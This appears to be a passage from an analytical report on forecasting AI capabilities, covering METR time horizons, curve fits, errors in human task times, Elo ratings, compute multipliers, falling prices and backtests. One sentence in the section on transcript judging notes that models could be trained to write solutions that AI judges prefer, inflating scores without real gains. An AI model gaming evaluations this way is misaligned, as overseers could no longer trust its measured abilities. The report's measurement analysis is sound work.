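METR's formula assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

logit(p) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Each model has its own ability α, while all models share the slope β and the curve f. The curve converts the time a task takes people into the task's typical difficulty for AI models. It can rise at varying rates or stay flat, but it can't fall. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

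The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. If the curve is taken literally, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings.

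To check that the bend was not an artifact of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups of families and predicted each group from the other four. Both versions of their model predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For individual AI models, the difference was usually too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the bend comes from the pooled results. The straight and curved fits nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the finding barely changes the horizons of current ones.

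METR's chart seems, in effect, to plot IRT ability on an axis labelled in minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability α to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. The straight-line fit uses each model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the model's overall position. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the odd behaviour of tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, but the spacing of the chart comes partly from the logistic formula, as it does in a capability index.

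The bigger risk comes from tasks longer than those in the old suite. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line for tasks that take people several days or weeks. If difficulty levels off again for a stretch, horizons could jump from 40 hours to 400 with little improvement in the models, and if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while ability keeps rising. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons so that readers can see these changes in slope. The November update has an appendix on diagnostics for its horizons, and this plot is the one a forecaster most needs for the new, longer tasks.

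Even where the trend is a straight line, time horizons are a useful measure only if the time a task takes people predicts reasonably well how hard it is for AI. It does on METR's software tasks as a whole. METR found a much weaker relationship for questions about videos, where a person may spend an hour watching before answering something simple. A longer horizon on those questions would be weak evidence of greater ability.

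### Errors in the human times

Errors in the task times also affect the horizon. METR compared the times of people who completed the same tasks and concluded that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For lengths that METR estimated without timing anyone, the factor is about four.

Random errors of this size don't cancel out among the longest tasks. The suite has few very long tasks, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a 12-hour task that was overestimated than a 35-hour task that was underestimated. The longest tasks are therefore easier, on average, than their listed lengths suggest, so a model that passes them gets too long a horizon.

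METR tried to measure this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, recording how far the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method itself relies on extrapolation, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A simpler test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

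METR also introduces an error in the opposite direction by averaging only the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and three others abandon counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November 2026 and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The corrections for random error and failed attempts might therefore largely cancel out, although nobody has established that they do.

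ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error in all the human times, as if METR had hired people who were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The arithmetic explains most of this. Multiplying all task lengths by a constant c multiplies all horizons by c, and

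ln(c × h) = ln c + ln h

The whole line on the chart moves up or down by ln c, and its slope stays the same. Such an error has a limited effect on a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months it shifts the forecast date of any milestone by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best people, whose times would be shorter than a typical professional's. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. But the error would have to be large to matter much. Suppose that the true length in minutes is the measured length to the power 1.1. A one-minute task would still take one minute, but a task measured at 10 hours would really take 19 hours. Even then, the doubling time would shrink by only 9%, because the trend covers such a wide range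 of lengths.

The doubling time is therefore the more trustworthy part of METR's result if the only concern is the accuracy of the human times. It is much less robust to changes in the tasks, and one revision of them shortened it by 21%.

### Estimating human time from model results

Timing people is slow, so a method called BRIDGE estimates human times from AI models' results. It fits an IRT model to those results to give every task a difficulty. It then fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, using the tasks whose human times are known. The line converts the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time, even if no person has attempted it. A forecaster could use this to put existing benchmarks on the time-horizon scale cheaply.

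The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows where this method can fail. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for models, the method would give both about the same length. Even a well-chosen estimate of about 8 minutes would be wrong by a factor of nearly four for each. Tasks that are quick for people but hard for models, such as the ARC visual puzzles, would get human times that are far too long.

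BRIDGE also can't raise the ceiling by itself. Like Fluid Benchmarking, it can't be used to estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has solved. The line relating difficulty to time is an extrapolation beyond the longest task that people have completed. So the method is better suited to filling gaps between timed tasks than to testing whether a model has reached a horizon of several weeks. It would be sensible to time people on a small sample of the new tasks and check whether the line predicts those times.

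### The price of longer tasks

The remaining option is to keep writing and timing longer tasks. If horizons grow tenfold a year, tasks have to become ten times as long each year to stay ahead, and each timed attempt takes ten times as many paid hours. People are also more likely to give up on a long task, so evaluators need more attempts for each success. Collecting human times for METR's first suite had already taken several researcher-years, and the set was still incomplete.

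A true 100-hour task has to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on what went wrong earlier. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could solve them in parallel. To be suitable for measurement, a long task also has to be self-contained, and a program has to be able to mark the result.

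Few jobs of that length fit the description. A project that takes a person several weeks usually involves colleagues, earlier decisions and goals that change along the way. To turn it into a test, the designer has to write down all the background and decide in advance what counts as success, which removes much of what made the project difficult. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A 100-hour horizon on tidy tasks would therefore be weaker evidence about 100-hour jobs than a one-hour horizon is about one-hour jobs.

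This argument is weaker in some fields. Making a program run faster or training a better small model can take a skilled person weeks, and a computer can still measure the result exactly. Long tasks like these would remain informative about AI research, where METR most wants to detect rapid progress. For most other work, a horizon doesn't measure what matters in practice, which is how much time people save by using a model. A model with a 27-hour horizon could save a company a lot of time or very little, depending on how long its staff take to describe each task and check the result.

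## Comparing models that already answer everything correctly

Two models that answer every item correctly get the same score, but one may write better answers, find a faster program or need less computing power. Evaluators who measure these differences can keep using their existing tasks instead of writing and timing ever longer ones.

### Head-to-head ratings

Elo ratings, which began as a way to rank chess players, need no answer key. Some public leaderboards show people two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. If the models' ratings are R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is:

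P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, so P is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A 100-point lead gives 64%. This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of the item, and one logit equals about 174 Elo points.

Ratings have no maximum. If each year's best model beats the previous year's 64% of the time, the top rating can rise by 100 points a year indefinitely. Ratings also work for tasks such as writing, which have no single correct answer.

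A model's rating is relative to its opponents, so the gap between two models can depend on which others are in the pool. Suppose A beats a weak model C 91% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and A and B win equally often against each other. This could happen if A's main strength is avoiding the mistakes that let a weak opponent win. A will rate about 200 points above B if most of the comparisons involve C, but about the same as B if most are between A and B.

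Judges' mistakes also limit how large a lead a model can have. If judges pick the better answer with probability q, a model whose answers are always better than its opponent's wins only a share q of the comparisons, so its lead can't exceed 400 × log₁₀(q / (1 − q)). In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. They estimate human agreement at 77%, even after the researchers discussed their disagreements and only strongly held preferences were counted. Judges who were right 77% of the time could put a perfect model at most 210 points ahead. The best AI judge agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, which corresponds to a limit of 70 points.

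As models improve, their answers may become harder to tell apart, which would push q towards 50%. The ratings would then bunch together even if the models were still improving at the same rate. Strong chess engines have a similar problem, because they nearly always draw from the normal starting position. If the stronger engine wins 2% of games and draws the rest, its rating lead is only 7 points. Tournament organisers therefore start the engines from unbalanced positions, just as benchmark designers write harder items.

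### Speed-ups and computing power

On an optimization task, an evaluator can measure how much a model improves something instead of whether it passes. If a model rewrites a 100-second program to run in 10 seconds, the speed-up is tenfold. A better model might get it down to 8 seconds, a 12.5-fold speed-up, although both models would pass any test that required only a faster program.

The best possible solution limits how much a model can speed up a program. If a program takes 100 seconds and has to spend 5 of them reading data from a disk, no model can achieve more than a 20-fold speed-up. The forecaster may not know whether the maximum speed-up is 20-fold or 200-fold, whereas an ordinary benchmark has a known nominal maximum of 100%. Speed-ups also depend on how badly written the original program was, though this cancels out when comparing two models on the same program.

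In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure how efficiently models use computing power in AI research. They keep the benchmark's eight tasks private. In an example task that they designed but didn't use, the model must choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task is the reference.

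compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a given score divided by the model's time to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the lower final score and count all 40 hours as the time that attempt took to reach it. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

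The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The frontier had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores from the same attempts, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's result scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the expert's |
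|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier nearly tripled while the final score rose by 13%. Over the whole period, relative final scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration.

The two trends can differ this much because improvements usually come more slowly late in an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 0.98 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1.00. A model that finishes at 0.98 gets a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 1.00 gets 1, so a 2% gain in the result doubles the multiplier. The multiplier is the right trend to extrapolate when forecasting how much computing time AI will save, but it is a poor guide to how much better the results will be. The choice of trend also matters for longer forecasts. In what Jaffe and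 Sherburn call a naive extrapolation, they put the recent multiplier trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

### When a model passes the human reference

The figure of 2.3 depends on which people set the reference. Because the reference is the best of several attempts, hiring more experts could only raise it and lower the models' multipliers. If the reference were twice as efficient on every task, all the multipliers would roughly halve, but the doubling time would barely change, as with time horizons.

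A single reference also has a floor and a ceiling. All models that finish below the expert's first submission get the same multiplier on that task. A model that beats the expert's best score gets credit for how soon it did so, but not for any further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale using models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references.

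The linking problem recurs here because the conversion assumes that one reference is more efficient than another by the same factor at every score, and that factor varies up to ninefold between tasks. Still, the trend seems robust to this choice. Comparing every model directly with the experts instead still gave a median doubling time between 2.5 and 3.0 months. One advantage of the scale over a capability index is that adding new models doesn't change the old ones' values.

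Newer references can't help compare models that have found the best possible solution. In the language task, some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reduce its error below a certain level. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which they expect the best possible result to be far beyond the experts'. But if two models both reach that result, they can differ only in speed, and neither can finish before its first scored experiment ends. If that experiment takes an hour, the multiplier against a reference that used all 40 hours can't exceed 40. A model series that started level with the reference and doubled its multiplier every three months would reach that limit in 16 months.

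The trend could also slow well before then. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that none contained an invented component. The models had tuned, combined or modified published methods, but further gains may require new ideas.

### The price of a fixed score

Once models can reach a given score, a forecaster can track the lowest price of reaching it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that this price falls by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) remains after a year. The estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. On GPQA Diamond, for example, a score of 75% cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a little under 18 months later.

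The price of reaching a given score keeps changing after a benchmark is saturated, and it is useful for predicting when people will be able to afford an existing ability. Suppose a company would automate a job if the price of a suitable model fell 100-fold. If prices fell 13-fold a year, that would take about 22 months. But the pace depends on how recently models first reached the score. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The company would wait 13 months at the first rate and three years at the second.

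Some of the early fall in price may come from competition rather than better technology, since developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Estimates of how fast prices fall also differ widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, both mathematics tests.

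A falling price is evidence that models are becoming more efficient at a level of ability they have already reached. The 13-fold annual fall could continue even if developers stopped improving their best models and only made existing ones cheaper. A score that no model has reached has no price, so the price data for that score can't begin until a model reaches it, which is the event the forecaster wants to predict. The forecaster could instead track the best score available for a dollar, which would record new levels of ability, but that score can't pass 100%.

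### Looking at how models reach correct answers

A transcript is the full record of a model's work on an item, including its reasoning, messages and use of tools. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether transcripts of correct answers can predict how well a model will do on harder items. The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

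1. They used seven or eight models from one half-year as references and eight from the next as targets.
2. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it.
3. They measured every model's ability on the remaining, harder items, using IRT, and kept the targets' results hidden.
4. They showed an AI judge two models' correct solutions to the same saturated item and asked which came from the more capable model. They then repeated the comparison with the order reversed.
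5. They converted the judge's choices into an estimate of each target's ability.

If the judge prefers the target to a reference in w of n comparisons, the conversion is:

ln( (w + 1) / (n − w + 1) ) = k × (target's ability − reference's ability)

The researchers estimated k from pairs of reference models whose abilities they knew. For example, if k is 0.8 and the judge prefers the target 70 times out of 100, the left side is 0.83 and the target is about 1.0 units more able. If the judge prefers the target every time, the estimated gap depends on the number of comparisons. It would be 5.8 units after 100 comparisons and 6.6 after 200, and both estimates are finite only because of the added 1s.

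Across 16 target models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In units of ability, the typical error was about 0.5, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline. Rating one transcript at a time, or using features such as length and word choice, was much less accurate.

The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if there had been no progress. An error of 0.5 is also large for comparing models of the same generation. In science, the eight models from early 2026 spanned only about 0.5 units from weakest to strongest, so the method couldn't rank them reliably. It did better in coding, where the typical error for that group was 0.3 and the models spanned about 1.0.

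### Which parts of a transcript matter

The researchers removed different parts of the transcripts and repeated the judging on a smaller set of items. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Field | Full transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools used |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools used |

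Reasoning mattered in every field except mathematics, where the effect could be due to chance. Tool use mattered in cybersecurity but not in coding, although it made up about half of the transcript in both. Removing the models' messages made no significant difference. The useful information was spread through the transcript. In coding and mathematics, dropping the first, middle or last third did not significantly reduce accuracy, while in cybersecurity the last third mattered most.

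Many developers hide their models' reasoning, which removes some of the most useful evidence. With reasoning hidden for all models, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding.

### Where transcript judging fails

In the main test, weaker models could still fail some of the items. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target model had solved, the method's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. In science, its error was 18% higher than the baseline's, though with a wide margin of error. The method is less accurate when every model answers everything correctly, especially on questions with short solutions.

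The judges can also miss mistakes. In one physics example, a judge preferred the stronger model's answer because it included a derivation, and didn't notice an error in it. If developers trained their models to write the kind of solution judges prefer, the estimates could rise without any gain in ability.

Forecasters have more trouble with a new kind of model. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units, so an evaluator relying on this method would have missed much of the jump in ability. The mean squared error was 6.2 for these reasoning models and 0.24 for the other models of the same period.

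The method still depends on harder items, because the researchers needed them to measure the reference models' abilities. An evaluator who ran out of items that new models fail would have to keep using old reference models. For science models from early 2026, the error rose from 0.25 with references from the previous half-year to 10.4 with references from 2023.

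## Choosing a growth curve and testing the forecast

Time horizons have no maximum and can keep rising for as long as models improve, but the forecaster still has to assume a growth curve. That assumption is uncertain, as the assumed ceiling is on an ordinary benchmark.

At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 will grow to about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. If the doubling time returns to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, the horizon will be about 89 hours, or just over two working weeks.

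### Five ways to extend 27 hours

Under exponential growth, the doubling time T stays the same:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here h₀ is today's horizon.

Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one's time, then n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. This total never exceeds T/(1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. With T = 3.6 and r = 0.9, that date is 36 months away.

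A broken trend switches from one doubling time to another. The table extrapolates from 27 hours in all these ways, and also along an S-curve that starts at the current pace and has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Growth curve | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours |
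| Faster than exponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 90 hours | 99 hours |
| Broken trend, 3.6 months until month 6, then 7 months | 155 hours | 510 hours |

The highest forecast is about four times the lowest after one year and more than 300 times the lowest after two. The S-curve and the slower exponential give nearly the same forecast after one year, even though the S-curve has almost levelled off by then and the exponential will keep growing indefinitely.

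### Reasons to expect a bend

In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) accepts the argument that growth must become faster than exponential before AI can do everything people can do. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. But METR adds that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is highly sensitive to exactly how growth speeds up, and that there is little data on this. In the table's third row, making each doubling 5% shorter instead of 10% lowers the one-year forecast only from 390 to 320 hours, but it lowers the two-year forecast from 37,000 to 6,500 hours.

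A simple model of errors shows why horizons might grow exponentially. If a task has n steps and an AI gets each one right with probability p, its chance of finishing the task is 50% when n = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues for the point that shrinking gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length. The calculation assumes that any single mistake makes the whole task fail. If AI agents got better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, task length could grow even faster.

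Very long tasks might also be easier than their length suggests. Cotra observes on Planned Obsolescence that people routinely divide a month-long project among several workers but can hardly divide an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour tasks and hand their work to one another, they might manage projects of any length. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague of hers suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. For METR's tasks, which run up to about 20 hours, a large team would need about as long as one person, so past time horizons provide almost no evidence about this effect.

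In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that growth in AI capability will accelerate as AI speeds up the research that improves it. They start from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they say puts the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their group's earlier scenario. They now expect AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Because their argument starts from METR's assessment, it also depends on the spacing of an index.

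There is also an argument for a slower pace. Reinforcement learning trains models by having them practise tasks and rewarding successful attempts. Developers recently increased the computing power they use for it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total. Horizons might then return to doubling every seven months, even if nothing had gone wrong.

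A one-off jump can look like a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores with several sets of trend lines. A jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the points quite well. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9. Growth accelerates in both versions, but a forecaster who treats the jump as part of the slope will project the jump forward every year. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human completion time are not equal steps in difficulty, so the tasks can also bend the trend line.

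### The dispute over METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had said that any such midpoint was far in the future.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve's midpoint is therefore at about 100 minutes and its ceiling, twice as high, at a little over three hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. That estimate was imprecise, but in February came Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours on the revised suite, with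 a lower bound of 5.3.

The curve levels off so early partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 10% adds about 190 to the total, while predicting double the first GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon adds only 29. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, whose horizons had risen by similar numbers of minutes. METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight. METR's choice is better for forecasting doublings, though it gives less weight to a slowdown at the end of the series.

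METR objects to logistic fits because data from the early part of the curve don't determine the ceiling. It had earlier found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, using models released up to March 2025. But this comparison can't show whether growth slows after that date. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone can't rule out either view, and they present their curve as a competing hypothesis, not as a rigorous forecast.

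### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split the horizon into two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component stands for ordinary training, and the reasoning component for training models to work through problems at length. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning component is zero for models that don't reason. γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. In the fit, the base component passes its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026.

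They prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. While all the curves are in their early stage, their growth rates add up and the product grows exponentially. Each curve that levels off removes its share of the growth rate, until the product levels off too. In this version the growth rate can only fall, but it rose in 2024 in METR's data. The fitted model can reproduce that rise because it adds reasoning as a new factor partway through.

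The published fit errors are weak evidence for this model. The mean squared error is 204 with logistic components, 2,875 with exponential components and 340 for METR's single exponential. The exponential version includes METR's curve as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to passes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on horizons. The differences in error therefore reflect the fitting method as well as the curves' shapes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

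Later models provide a better test. The two-component curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Extending GPT-5's horizon at a seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours for that date. The reasoning component was then just past its midpoint, so it could at most double. If the base component had nearly levelled off, the plateau would be at most about 14 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of 27 hours in November and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

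METR's original exponential was also too low, since the same extension gives only 10 or 11 hours for November. The change of suite makes both comparisons rough, but real growth was faster than either side of the dispute had projected.

The two forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues' component model levels off unless there is another breakthrough as important as reasoning, while a continued exponential assumes that such breakthroughs will keep coming. If the component model's forecast fails, anyone can make the model fit by adding a third component. To make it testable, a forecaster would have to say in advance what evidence would count as a new component and how much that component could add.

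### Converting an index into hours

A forecaster can instead extend an ability index and convert the result into a time horizon. The formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* turns a model's estimated ability C into a horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

With ability rising by 0.55 units a year, the doubling time is

ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years

or about 4 months. The paper's main text says about 5 months and a footnote says about 4. The formula supports the footnote, and 5 months corresponds to the lower end of the paper's confidence interval, 0.45 units a year.

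Because the formula is exponential, an error of only 0.19 units in C doubles the horizon, and the paper's ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another. On Epoch AI's current index, one doubling corresponds to roughly 4.5 points. Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-6 Astra, 166 and 169, convert to 36 and 57 hours. Both exceed the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues gave as the maximum for public models. This may be because the new suite is harder, or because the formula does not hold this far above GPT-5, the strongest model in the 2025 ability estimates.

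The paper tested the formula by fitting the line on a random 60% of the models with known horizons and checking it on the rest, which gave the R² of 0.85. The same test gave 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond alone and 0.97 for FrontierMath, though only about ten models were in both the FrontierMath and METR data. But a random split puts old and new models in both groups, so it tests how well the formula estimates missing horizons for models from the same period. A forecaster needs to know how well a line fitted to old models predicts new ones.

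Forecasters who give a horizon in weeks should state how many hours they count as a week. The paper projects an ability of about 4.4 for October 2028 and converts this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks of 40 hours each.

### Predicting Opus 4.6 before METR measured it

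One forecaster tried such a conversion in February 2026, before METR had published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. He added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, refitted it on ten difficult benchmarks and related the resulting ability estimates to the horizons of eight recent models. He had only three or four scores for each of the two new models, mostly from the developers.

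The estimate for Codex was close to his followers' average guess of 8.7 hours. The estimate for Opus was far above their average guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because Opus had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the fit. He distrusted this result and guessed 8.7 hours himself.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder. Gemini ranked first at 11 hours, and Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although nothing about Codex or Opus had changed. METR's corrected estimate for Opus was just under 12 hours, so the high first estimate may have been closer to the truth than his cautious guess, but METR's interval is too wide for us to tell.

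A conversion can get the trend right but still get the level wrong. Horizons estimated from WeirdML doubled about every five months, similar to METR's at the time, but were almost four times as long as METR's.

### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares converted horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam extrapolates from Epoch AI's index to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares each company's data with that company's own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

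Part of the larger gap comes from the conversion. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and on METR's fit for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about a tenth. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours therefore implies a 50% horizon of roughly 130 to 270 hours, five to ten times the longest that METR measured in November. If the 50% horizon is instead METR's 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be between 2.7 and 5.4 hours. That is still 13 to 27 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the gap Naam found is real, but smaller than the most striking ratios suggest.

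In an addendum to his article, Naam responds to three objections, two of which concern his data. The first is that Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure, and the conversion problem supports this objection. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. His comparison can't show whether this is true, because he uses little or no Anthropic data. He criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

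The third objection is that some of the real tasks may be impossible, and even a small share of these would greatly shorten the measured horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible at any length, perhaps because the model lacks a password or the request contradicts itself. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required odds from 4:1 to 16:1. With METR's slope of 0.6 for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon becomes ten times shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks put a hidden ceiling on the success rate used to calculate a time horizon, just as faulty items lower the ceiling of a benchmark.

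Impossible tasks are unlikely to explain everything. Hong found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, did Epoch's own work to the standard it sets for employees. The weaker results on METR's open-ended tasks support the same conclusion.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each it would delay every milestone by 18 months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's pace, and as models improve, staff may give them harder work, which would hold the measured horizon down.

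### Backtesting with a moving cut-off

A backtest checks directly whether a method can forecast:

1. Choose a cut-off date and remove everything published after it, including later corrections.
2. Fit the curve and record a forecast, with its interval, for fixed periods ahead, such as 6 and 12 months.
3. Compare the forecast with what happened.
4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat, then do the same with a simple rival method.

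For time horizons, it makes sense to express errors as ratios. The example below extends each record at a seven-month doubling time, which METR had published before any of these cut-offs. The target is Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026.

| Latest record at the cut-off | Months ahead | Forecast | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 121 minutes | 9.7 | 5.3 hours | 2.3 |
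| GPT-5, 214 minutes | 6.0 | 6.5 hours | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 2.4 | 6.8 hours | 1.8 |

All three forecasts are too low by about a factor of two. But they are tested against the same outcome, so they are much weaker evidence than three separate tests. That outcome is also uncertain, since every forecast is inside the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 or at its edge. The shorter forecasts are little more accurate than the longest, which suggests a jump or a measurement error at the end more than a slope that was wrong throughout.

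The example also breaks the first rule, because its starting values come from the suite that METR revised in January 2026. A forecaster in April 2025 would have had an estimate of 94 minutes for o3 and would have forecast 4.1 hours. The problem grew when METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in its analysis that had lengthened recent horizons. Evaluators also cannot always re-estimate earlier models on a new suite. METR (2026) did so for only 14 of 33 models in the January revision, partly because some were no longer available. Forecasters should therefore save a dated copy of the data with every forecast.

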